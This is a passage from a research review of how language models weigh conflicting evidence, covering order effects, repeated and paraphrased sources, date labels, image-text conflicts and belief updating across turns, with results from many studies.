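| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The gains grow as the system answers fewer questions. With the incorrect page first, they rise from 3.6 points at the 75 percent target to 14.4 at 25 percent. The comparison at 25 percent is slightly uneven, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered far more than a quarter of the questions when ranked by confidence. They were probably so close to certain on most questions that no cutoff could separate those questions. The other four models answered nearly equal shares under both methods, and their gain from the new score still averaged about 13 points.

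The score is hard to use mainly because Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition. A working system would have no label showing that the incorrect page comes first in its prompt, and with such a label it could discard that page. The researchers also tried a version trained on a different signal, a large drop in confidence compared with the correct-page-only prompt. It detected errors less well than plain confidence did in both hard conditions.

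Even the classifier's success within a condition may be partly due to repeated questions. The 920 items come from 81 questions, so a random split would put most questions in both the training and the test data. Because the classifier receives a representation of the question, it could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong without learning anything about conflict. Putting all items on the same question in either the training or the test data would rule this out.

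### The first results on the same benchmark

The primacy that Han and colleagues found in all six models was less consistent in the original experiments. *HealthContradict* reports results for eight models. Four did better with the correct page first, and four did better with it second. The gaps were mostly larger in the first group, at 13.4 points for GPT-4o, 7.0 for a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, 5.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Among the other four, the gaps were 5.9 points for a medical model with one billion parameters, 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and less than 1 for the remaining two. One of those two, Llama-3.2-1B, answered YES most of the time whatever it was given, so its small gap is little indication of how it weighs evidence.

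Two models appear in both papers, and their results differ even though the questions and pages are the same. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 5.2 points in the original experiment and 9.0 in the later one. Meditron3-8B's gap rose from almost nothing to 7.2 points, and its accuracy with only the incorrect page fell from 60.8 to 42.8 percent. The prompt format may be responsible, since Han and colleagues put the text into each model's chat format where it had one. Behera and colleagues also found that a different template could nearly remove a model's primacy effect, so the size of the gap depends on both the model and the prompt.

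In the original experiment, Meditron3-8B was right on 79.6 percent of items with the correct page first and 79.8 percent with it second. Swapping the pages changed about one answer in ten, but the changes went from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right, so they nearly cancelled out.

On individual questions, a model can go against its average tendency. When asked whether cell phones can cause cancer, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered YES when the correct page came first and correctly answered NO when it came second. Meditron3-8B answered NO both times, but its confidence rose from 62 to 86 percent when the correct page came second.

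### Larger models and models that reason

Han and colleagues tested only open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They did not let the models write out any reasoning, and switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They took the probabilities of YES and NO as the next word, discarded every other word and rescaled the two to add up to 100 percent. If a model gave YES a probability of 1 percent and NO 0.01 percent, with the rest going to words that begin a longer answer, the method would record 99 percent confidence in YES. Such cases may be rare, since the prompt asked for only YES or NO, but the method could not record an answer that the pages disagreed.

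One harmful page can also make larger models much less accurate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) had models write free-form answers to health questions and used another model to classify the answers. On 27 questions from one of the collections used to build HealthContradict, GPT-4.1 was right 89 percent of the time without a page and 38 percent with a harmful one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 82 to 43 percent.

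The order effect also appears in GPT-4o, which had the largest gap of the eight models in the original experiment. Reasoning seems to help more than size alone. Li and colleagues found that position had almost no effect on models that reason before answering, but only one of their documents was meant to contain the answer.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested 12 models on real conflicts between sources, though not on web pages. Written passages contradicted facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". The database facts were wrong in one set of 802 questions, and the passages were wrong in another. The prompt warned the models that the evidence might conflict.

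For GPT-5.1 and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reversing the order changed the share of fully correct answers by less than 1 point in both sets. Qwen3-8B's share was 8.7 points higher with the correct evidence first when the database facts were wrong, but 0.9 points lower when the passages were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with the correct evidence last, by 3.7 and 7.6 points in the two sets. With its thinking mode on, these gaps shrank to 2.6 and 4.5 points.

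A model with a small gap could still fail to tell which source to trust. GPT-5.1 gave fully correct answers to only 32 percent of the questions when the database facts were wrong and 52 percent when the passages were wrong. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, 2025) likewise found that neither reasoning nor greater size reliably helped models reach the conclusions medical experts drew from the same studies.

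The best evidence on the newest models comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), which tested ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on invented facts that no model could know from training. In one test, the prompt contained the full text of five short documents, and the first document supported either the right or the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu detected no order effect in nine of the ten models. But the documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, and having all of them at once may have made the question easy. Two long web pages of similar persuasiveness could still produce an effect.

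The order mattered much more when the models had to search. The first page of results listed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document, and the model could search or open a document only three times in total. In nine models, listing the wrong document ahead of the right one raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth model was unclear because some responses were missing.

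Opus 5 was misled mainly because it did not open the right document. When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43 percent of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in more than 90 percent of runs and still gave the wrong answer in about two thirds of those runs, so failing to open it cannot be the main cause of their order effect.

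## Contested questions with several pages on each side

A search on a contested question usually returns more than two pages, and some of them may repeat the same argument. A model's answer can depend on how many pages take each side and how much they overlap, as well as on their order. Researchers can compare these influences using GroupQA, a dataset that Atharv Naphade published in January 2026. It has 1,635 yes/no questions and 15,058 web passages, about nine per question.

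*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) had already reported both effects in older models, which were sensitive to the order of conflicting evidence and tended to choose the side with more of it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) introduced a set of contested questions similar to GroupQA's, with web paragraphs supporting Yes and No. GroupQA adds tests of what happens as passages on one side accumulate.

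### How GroupQA works

The questions cover 95 topics, from volcanology to ufology. For each question, Naphade ran two Google searches, one worded to find support for Yes and the other for No, and took the top ten results from each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each page's stance as affirmative, negative or neutral. It also rated each page's strength, where "strong" meant the page contained citations, data or expert testimony. Naphade checked 100 of the stance labels by hand and agreed with 99.

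Naphade dropped neutral pages, which were no use for the experiments, and kept the paragraph from each remaining page that was most similar to the question. A question stayed in the dataset if it had at least one page on each side, and 87 percent did. Because there was a separate search for each of the two answers, a question can count as contested here even if nearly all experts agree on it.

GroupQA has no answer key, so its experiments measure how far documents move a model from the answer it gives from stored knowledge. To measure belief, the experiments had the model assign probabilities to Yes and No that added up to 1, using only the documents. If a model put Yes at 0.7 without documents and 0.4 with them, its belief in Yes would have fallen by 0.3 and its answer would have changed to No. Other prompts required only a Yes or No.

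### The size of the order effect

Naphade tested order by giving each model equal evidence for and against its prior answer, with the confirming evidence either first or last. All the models were more likely to keep their prior answer when the confirming evidence came first, which is a primacy effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping the prior answer was 3.5 percent higher in that order, a difference of at most 3.5 percentage points whether the figure is relative or absolute.

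That is much less than the 11-point average gap between the two orders in the experiment with two health pages. The documents in GroupQA were single paragraphs, while the health pages averaged more than 2,000 words. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of the largest model in the health experiment, and it changed only 12.1 percent of its prior answers overall, so order had few answers to affect.

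The 3.5 percent is a net figure, like the accuracy gap in a swap test, so more of the model's answers may depend on order than the figure indicates.

As in the health experiment, the prompt put the question before the documents, so the first document was also the one nearest the question. The prompt also numbered the documents, and a model could take "Document 1" as a sign of rank. But GroupQA gives no source names or publication dates, so a model could favor documents by date only if the text itself contained dates.

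### Repetition compared with order

Naphade next gave the models up to ten documents that all opposed their prior answer. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one, written by a version of GPT-4o. A Bayesian reader would learn far more from the distinct documents. If each page has a likelihood ratio of 4, two independent pages raise even odds to 16 to 1 (94 percent), while a page and its paraphrase raise them only to 4 to 1 (80 percent).

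Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up its prior answer on 75.6 percent of questions when given paraphrases and on 63.7 percent when given distinct documents. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the shares were 76.5 and 67.6 percent. Llama-3.1-70B responded more to distinct documents when there were only one or two, but more to paraphrases as the number grew.

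The differences of 12 and 9 points are larger than Llama's order effect, but they come from other models and from prompts in which nothing supported the prior answer. Naphade also ran a version that started with one document on each side and then added more. In this version, the models changed their answers much less often and needed more documents to do so. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did, but in some smaller models paraphrases still had more influence on average.

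Once the prompt includes a page from the other side, it is no longer clear that a paraphrase sways a model more than a new document does. Repetition can still be a problem even if the paraphrase has less effect, because it contains almost no new evidence, and giving it even half the weight of an independent document would be too much.

Naphade also calculated a flip threshold, the average number of opposing documents needed to reverse a model's answer. With distinct documents, the threshold was 1.27 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.52 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Every reversal takes at least one document, so an average of 1.27 means that at least 73 percent of Llama's reversals took only one.

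Naphade calls Llama the most decisive model for this reason, but the threshold includes only questions on which the model changed its answer. Suppose a model reverses its answer on three questions out of 100, after one, one and two documents, and keeps its answer on the other 97. Its threshold is 1.33, though most people would call it stubborn. The threshold measures how quickly a model changes its answer, so it has to be read alongside the share of answers that change.

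The paraphrases might have worked well because the language model that wrote them stated the argument more plainly than the original page. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked four models about fictional events and found that the models gave fewer correct answers, by 2 to 6 points, when given a single paraphrased document instead of the original. Their paraphrases were evidently no easier to use, although a text can be more persuasive even when it is harder to extract a fact from.

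Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition from the number of sources. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, one from a government body and the other from a social media user. They ran every prompt in all possible orders, so position could not favour either side. The models generally preferred the government body's table, but all of them preferred the social media user's table when it appeared twice.

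Repeating that table under the same user's name moved the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user moved it by 34 points. When the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the preference moved by only 6 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and gave little weight to the second source. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preference.

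Wording also matters, and its effect differs between models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on claims about invented people. Each model read one or more news reports that all made the same claim, then was asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last column, each model also saw a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

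| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Identical copies had a large effect on the two small models, but the rise from 64 to 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemini responded strongly to different wordings, which GroupQA's paraphrases supplied. Ten identical copies persuaded the two small models less often than three did.

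A note saying that three reports were really one had no significant effect on the small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. A reader who saw the note should trust the claim about as much as after a single report, but the model went from accepting 64 percent of the claims to accepting none. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note.

Repetition has far less effect when a model only has to find a fact. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, no document contradicted another, and none of the models could know the answers from training. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 72.6 percent of the time with one document, 72.1 percent with five copies of it and 71.6 percent with five paraphrases. Its accuracy was higher, at 87.8 percent, with five documents of different genres, such as a news story and an encyclopedia entry.

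The effect of order is also easier to remove than the effect of repetition. Reversing the documents and averaging the answers cancels an order effect between two pages, but a repeated page remains repeated in every order. A system would have to discard duplicates before the model reads them, and paraphrases are harder to recognise than exact copies.

### Whether a model can say what influenced it

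A user who suspects an order effect might simply ask the model about it. GroupQA gives two reasons to distrust the reply.

Naphade told the models to reason step by step about the evidence after they had given their probabilities. Their beliefs barely changed, and Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly rationalised the answer they already had. The design makes that result more likely, because the first answer was already in the conversation when the reasoning began. Reasoning before answering may work better, since turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode made its order gaps somewhat smaller in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

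Naphade also asked the models which document would have the most impact if removed. An experimenter can check the answer by removing the documents one at a time. Llama-3.1-70B named the right document on only 26 percent of questions. A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time with four documents and 10 percent with ten, so the model may have done better than chance on the longer lists.

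The models were much better at describing the conflicting documents than at explaining how they had chosen between them. Those that Naphade examined noticed the conflict in about 90 percent of cases or more, and matched documents to the side they supported at least 76 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may not be model errors, since GPT-4o mini labelled whole pages and the models saw only one paragraph from each.

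Schuster and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They asked models which of two kinds of source was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, the two preferences were opposite. Stated preferences were therefore a fair guide to which source a model favoured, but they usually exaggerated the strength of that preference.

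Neither study asked a model whether order had swayed it. A reply that order made no difference would be weak evidence, because the model has seen the documents in only one order and would have to predict its answer to a prompt it never received. A swap test produces that second answer directly, with one more run.

### Summaries of opposing news articles

Order can also affect an answer that takes no side. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) sorted 120 US news articles about abortion into 40 triplets, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every triplet in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

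Ma compared each summary with its three source articles using three automatic measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share, allowing gaps. BERTScore matches each word in the summary to the word in the article with the most similar meaning in context, so it can detect paraphrases. SummaC estimates whether the article supports the statements in the summary.

Only BERTScore showed a reliable primacy effect. Articles of every stance scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, out of a maximum of 1, when they came first than when they came second or third. The second and third positions did not differ, so there was no sign of a U shape. Position accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4 percent for the opposing ones.

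ROUGE-L scores were also somewhat higher for the first article, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference for the supportive articles was closest to significance (p = 0.055). SummaC scores did not differ significantly by position, and the differences had no consistent direction.

Ma suggests that the model adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of whichever article it reads first. But if it borrowed much of the vocabulary, the ROUGE-L scores should have shown a clearer effect. The statistical test may have been too weak to detect it, because it treated the scores as unrelated even though each article appeared in all three positions. Comparing each article's scores across positions would have removed the large differences between articles and probably made the test more sensitive.

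It is also hard to tell what a BERTScore difference of 0.03 would mean to a reader. None of the three measures shows whether a summary favours one side, or how many of its sentences describe each position. A summary could resemble the first article slightly more and still treat all three articles fairly. People who don't know the order of the articles could judge which side each summary favours. This would measure bias more directly, and it could show whether the effect extends beyond one model and one political topic.

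## Experiments in which the later source wins, or the direction changes

Every model that Han and colleagues tested favoured the earlier health page on average, and the GroupQA models also favoured earlier evidence. Other experiments have found a preference for later evidence, sometimes in the same models. In one of these experiments, changing the prompt's layout reversed the preference.

### A written summary against a series of numbers

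In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a series of risk readings and a summary in words of how the risk had risen or fallen, then asked whether the risk would be above or below 0.5 one minute later. The readings and the summary supported opposite answers.

In the simplest test, the two accounts, a summary and a set of readings, covered the same period and nothing indicated which was right, so a model's accuracy showed only which account it followed. Nearly all the models were more likely to follow an account when it came last, a recency effect. Position made more difference to the summary than to the readings. The Qwen3 models preferred the readings, and some of the larger ones were right less than half the time when the summary was correct.

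In another test, the accounts covered different periods and the newer one was always right. In one example, the readings were high from 14:02 to 14:09, the summary described a low risk from 14:26 to 14:33, and the question was about 14:34. The researchers put the newer account first in some prompts and last in others, which separates the effect of its date from that of its position. The models followed the newer account fairly consistently in either position, and generally did better when it came last.

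Preferring the newer account was sensible because it was closer to the time in question. But the newer account was never wrong, so the test cannot show whether the models give new evidence too much weight.

Carletti and colleagues also tested reliability. They deleted half of the readings, or added a note that the summary came from partly corrupted data, and counted the undamaged account as correct. Most models did worse than in the test with different periods, and order still mattered. The researchers conclude that models respond less to reliability than to dates. But the damage was mild. In one example the surviving readings were 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, and a careful reader might well have trusted them over an intact summary describing a high risk.

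The models did worst when a forecasting tool's output contradicted the observations. The forecast was always wrong, although the prompt described it as based on those same observations. The Qwen3 and Gemma models' accuracy was often near zero when the forecast came last, and much higher when the observations did. Llama and Mistral relied on the forecast much less.

Two of these Qwen3 models were also tested in the health experiment, where they strongly favoured the first page. One difference is that Han and colleagues put the question before the pages, while Carletti and colleagues put it after the accounts. A preference for whichever source is next to the question would explain both results.

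### Dates as a rival cue

Dates can have a larger effect than position, even when they give no information about the content. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models two versions of a Wikipedia page and a question about a particular day. Each version had a revision timestamp and a separate date when the copy was supposedly collected.

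In one example, a version from August 2024 listed an ice hockey player's team as Columbus, and a version from July 2025 listed it as Boston. The question was about 16 July 2025, so Boston was correct. The researchers labelled one version as collected on 16 July and the other on 17 July, then swapped the labels. They tested both orders of the versions and averaged the results, so position could not favour either one.

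Accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version had the 16 July label. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 77.1 to 28.3 percent. In a repeat on 128 other pages, the models were told not to choose by collection date, but their accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points, about as much as without the instruction.

The models seem to have matched the date in the question with the date on the label. This is not the date preference that Fang and colleagues found, because the older version had the earlier of the two collection dates. Two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost no more than 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, so the weakness may be limited to less capable models.

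A date can also change the order of documents before the generator sees them. Fang and colleagues added artificial dates to passages and had seven language models rerank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list, by as many as 95 places.

### An image or recording against a description

Users sometimes describe an attachment wrongly. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conflict by pairing images and speech recordings with written descriptions that contradicted them. The attachment and the description swapped places, while the instruction to answer from the attachment always came first and the question and its two possible answers always came last.

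Three vision models and three speech models each answered questions about images or recordings from two datasets of 240 items. Given only the image or recording, they were right 88 to 99 percent of the time. The models were also tested with a description that contradicted the image or recording. On both of its datasets, every model chose the answer matching the image or recording more often when the description came first, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. For Idefics3 on one set of images, the share of these answers rose from 66.9 to 95.0 percent. For Qwen2-Audio on one set of recordings, it rose from 6.0 to 31.3 percent, so the model still followed the description most of the time.

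Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also mean that the description had more influence when it came last. The result is therefore a general recency effect, not a special advantage for late images. The effect also depends on the conflict. When the description was about something else, moving the attachment to the end changed the share of correct answers by −2.1 to +5.8 points.

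Telling the models which source to trust did not remove the order effect. When the researchers told the models in the vision tests to prioritise the image if the description conflicted with it, the effect was 89 to 145 percent of its original size. In one speech test, the effect was 22.5 points with a neutral prompt, 27.5 with the standard instruction and 34.6 with a stronger one. Such an instruction may still raise accuracy in both orders.

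The researchers then replaced the image with a correct description, so that two texts disagreed. All six combinations of vision model and dataset had shown recency when one source was an image. With two texts, the effect of order ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points across the same six, so its direction changed in at least one of them.

Moving the instructions can reverse the direction too. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that a model relied more on the text when it came before the image, a primacy effect. Their prompts put the task instructions and a warning about the text in the same block as the text itself, so all three moved together.

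Li, Wang and colleagues compared two prompt layouts on 807 questions, using a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the instructions and warning moved along with the evidence, putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 percentage points. When the instructions and warning stayed at the start, putting the image last raised that share by 9.5 points. A swap test can therefore show the wrong direction for an order effect if anything besides the evidence moves.

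### One disagreement in ten templates

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) studied how much the wording of a prompt matters in one model, Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained two short blocks of text recommending different project management terms, such as Agile and Waterfall, followed by a question about which to use. For each pair of terms, Fitch tested both orders of the blocks and swapped the terms between blocks, so any general preference for one term cancelled out.

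Fitch repeated this with ten templates. They differed in whether the blocks had neutral labels, whether the two blocks used identical sentences apart from the recommended term, and how often a phrase such as "is Agile" appeared. The model showed primacy on average with all ten, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold.

The results are log-odds in nats, so a change of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Fitch reports half-effects, which are half the difference in log-odds between the two orders. Moving an answer from second place to first therefore changes its log-odds by twice the reported half-effect $h$, which multiplies its odds by $e^{2h}$.

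The table converts four of the ten results to probabilities. The last two columns show an answer's probability when it comes first and when it comes second, assuming that the model otherwise finds both answers equally likely.

| Template | Half-effect | Odds multiplied by | Probability if first | Probability if second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official and update labels, different sentences, phrase in one block | 0.172 | 1.4 | 54% | 46% |
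| Neutral labels, identical sentences, phrase in both blocks | 0.485 | 2.6 | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral labels, different sentences, no phrase | 0.635 | 3.6 | 65% | 35% |
| Neutral labels, identical sentences, no phrase | 0.884 | 5.9 | 71% | 29% |

With neutral labels and identical sentences, primacy was stronger without the repeated phrase, although one might expect the phrase to strengthen primacy by letting the model copy the word that first followed it. With official and update labels, removing the phrase from identical sentences made no clear difference.

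How a block described its term mattered more than where the block appeared. In one template, one block described its term as the newly updated specification, "effective now", and the other described its term as the required one "per official guidelines". Being the update rather than the guideline multiplied an answer's odds by about 8, while coming first multiplied them by 1.7. These figures imply a probability of about 79 percent for the update when it came first and 69 percent when it came second.

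Fitch used only 13 pairs of terms, all from project management, and prompts of a few sentences. The confidence intervals come from resampling those 13 pairs, so they do not account for variation across topics, document lengths or models. Even so, the effect varied between templates, which suggests that a single measured effect may not be a property of the model.

The Gemma results also count against the idea that models simply favour the source nearest the question. Fitch put the question after both blocks, as Carletti and colleagues did, but found that the earlier block had more influence.

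### When a fact changes several times

If a context records several changes to the same fact, the latest value is the current one, and giving an earlier value is an error. Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on lists of such changes in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*. One list gave 13 presidents of Italy in sequence, from Alcide De Gasperi to Sergio Mattarella, and the model had to return the first and last names.

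The researchers used 164 real lists averaging about nine values each, and 200 lists of random words with 32 to 512 values. On the real lists, Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the first value 96.3 percent of the time and the last value 75.6 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy on random lists of 32 values, including results from two attempts to help the models find the last value.

| Model | First value | Last value | Last value, numbered list | Last value, told to overwrite earlier ones |
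|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 72.2% | 38.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 18.7% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 27.0% | 47.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 55.3% | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 81.3% |

Numbering the entries roughly halved the accuracy of two models with more than 70 billion parameters, which had started between 55 and 73 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 20 points. Showing the models two solved examples helped more reliably, though not in every case. For Qwen2.5-72B, it raised accuracy from 55.3 to 66.7 percent.

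A low score on the last value does not always mean primacy. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers tended towards the beginning of the list, while Qwen2.5-7B's were mostly near the end, and some were not on the list at all. Qwen2.5-7B apparently found the right region but not the exact entry, which is closer to imprecise recency. The task also didn't require the models to judge which source to believe, since the instructions defined the correct answers by their place in the list.

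Two related studies found that earlier values interfere with later ones. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked models only for the final values, which came just before the question. Accuracy still fell towards zero as the number of overwritten values grew, and the wrong answers were earlier values from the sequence. Telling the models to ignore earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models. People who learn pairs of words usually show the opposite pattern.

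### Which explanations researchers have tested

The direction of the order effect can depend on the model. For *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman wrote pairs of documents on invented topics, one in the style of a trustworthy source and one in the style of a less trustworthy source. The two documents gave slightly different figures. Ahdritz and Kleiman mixed these pairs with irrelevant web pages and told the models to discard less trustworthy sources.

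When a Wikipedia-style article contradicted a Reddit-style post, Llama 3.3 70B was about 19 points more accurate with the article first, and GPT-4o was about 22 points more accurate with it last. Across all 12 pairs of sources, Llama did better with the trustworthy source first (the difference was significant for 11 pairs), while GPT-4o did better with it last (significant for 8). Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini showed little order effect for most pairs.

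The instruction to discard poor sources evidently did not prevent order effects in Llama and GPT-4o. The experiment randomized the order of the documents instead of swapping them in matched pairs of prompts, but differences this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, the direction can differ between tasks for the same model. In the original health experiment, GPT-4o did better with the correct page first. The two experiments used different prompts and documents, and may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Liu, Gu and colleagues suggest that, among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, direction depends on the model family. They base this partly on a comparison with Llama-2-7B in the 2023 experiment, so differences in set-up could also contribute. The causal mask cannot explain why direction varies between these models, because they all have one.

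Researchers have also changed the template directly. The strongest evidence is that the order effect in Qwen2.5-VL-3B reversed when only the placement of the instructions changed. Other prompt details can change which source a model follows without necessarily changing the order effect. When Carletti and colleagues changed the order of the answer options or the letters assigned to them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy shifted by an average of 20 points with conflicting sources, but by no more than 2 points with a single source.

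Experiments also tested the type of source. The same vision models consistently favored the later source when given an image and a text, but not when given two texts. The reason is unknown. Adding 64 or 256 filler tokens between the sources increased the order effect in five of the six vision combinations and reduced it in the other, so distance alone does not explain it.

It is less clear whether models favour later text because they read it as a correction. Qiao and colleagues came close to testing this when they told models to overwrite earlier values. The instruction raised accuracy on the last value by only 0.5 to 8.5 points on the random lists of 32 values, and it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the real lists. If Gemma had treated the update in Fitch's update template as a correction of the guideline before it, the update should have done better in second place, but it did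 worse. Neither experiment compared the same two contradictory documents with and without an explicit statement that the second corrected the first.

The effect of the question's position is also only inferred from separate experiments. Response mode, a central factor in the 1992 model of human belief, could not explain any of these differences, because the language models always answered after receiving all the evidence.

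## Language models tested with designs from psychology

The 1992 belief-adjustment model predicts that, for a short, simple series of conflicting evidence, people show recency when they judge after each piece of evidence and primacy when they judge only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR) tests whether the timing of the question has the same effect on language models.

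One study compared asking models for judgments as the evidence was presented with asking only at the end. Many models diverged from people, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. Taken literally, the study's title would mean that models show primacy when they judge step by step and recency when they judge only at the end. The abstract does not break the results down by method or give effect sizes, so the case for that pattern depends on other experiments.

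### Earlier answers as commitments

A language model keeps nothing from one question to the next except the text in its context, so an experimenter can get a step-by-step response in two ways. In a running conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in the context, and the model processes them again with each new piece of evidence. Alternatively, the experimenter can put each question in a fresh prompt that contains the evidence so far but none of the earlier answers. The last fresh prompt is the same as the prompt for an end-of-sequence response, so the earlier questions cannot affect the final answer. If the timing of questions affects a model's final answer, the cause must be the earlier questions and answers in the context, or the way the conversation splits up the evidence.

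A model's answers can depend on its earlier answers as well as on the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere. When a model gave all the values in one list, each new value depended partly on the earlier ones. The resulting curves were more coherent than when it gave each value separately, but less faithful to the original points. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models' probability estimates changed substantially with the order of the questions.

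Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to measure how a model's earlier answer influences a later one. Eight models repeatedly estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Including a model's previous estimate in the prompt increased the average error of all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the study's main model, including the previous estimate made the new one worse in 46 percent of cases and better in 30 percent.

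The researchers then kept the current patient data fixed and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, so about a third of the difference carried over. Some carry-over is reasonable, because an earlier estimate may reflect measurements that the new prompt leaves out. But Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, so its earlier estimates contained little useful information, though a more accurate model might benefit from seeing its own earlier estimates.

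Zeng and Zhang also kept the previous estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. A low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, so they divided each rise by the distance to 100 percent and each fall by the distance to zero. The contrast assumption in the 1992 model makes the same adjustment. Qwen3-8B still responded more to strong signs of worsening after this adjustment. In the 1992 model, this difference in sensitivity would change the size of an order effect but not its direction.

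If a model's earlier estimates pull its later ones toward them, the early evidence keeps more of its influence, which favours primacy. This would explain why models that judge step by step might show primacy where people show recency, but Zeng and Zhang did not reorder any evidence to test it.

### Evidence that arrives over several turns

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared running conversations with fresh prompts in seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. A Bayesian who initially considers every degree of bias equally likely gives heads a probability of

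$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}$$

after $h$ heads in $t$ flips. Six heads in eight flips give 70 percent, whatever their order.

The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 percent, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100. Putting the same flips into one prompt, instead of giving one flip per turn, visibly changed the smaller models' predictions, but the difference shrank as model size increased. The flips were in the same order in both formats, so this difference comes from how they were presented and shows neither primacy nor recency.

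In another task, the models judged who was at fault in 100 personal conflicts described on Reddit. They either read each story in parts or advised a simulated user who told it over several messages. The models that gave advice were less likely to blame the user, especially early on. The larger models corrected much of this bias as more of the story emerged, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the user.

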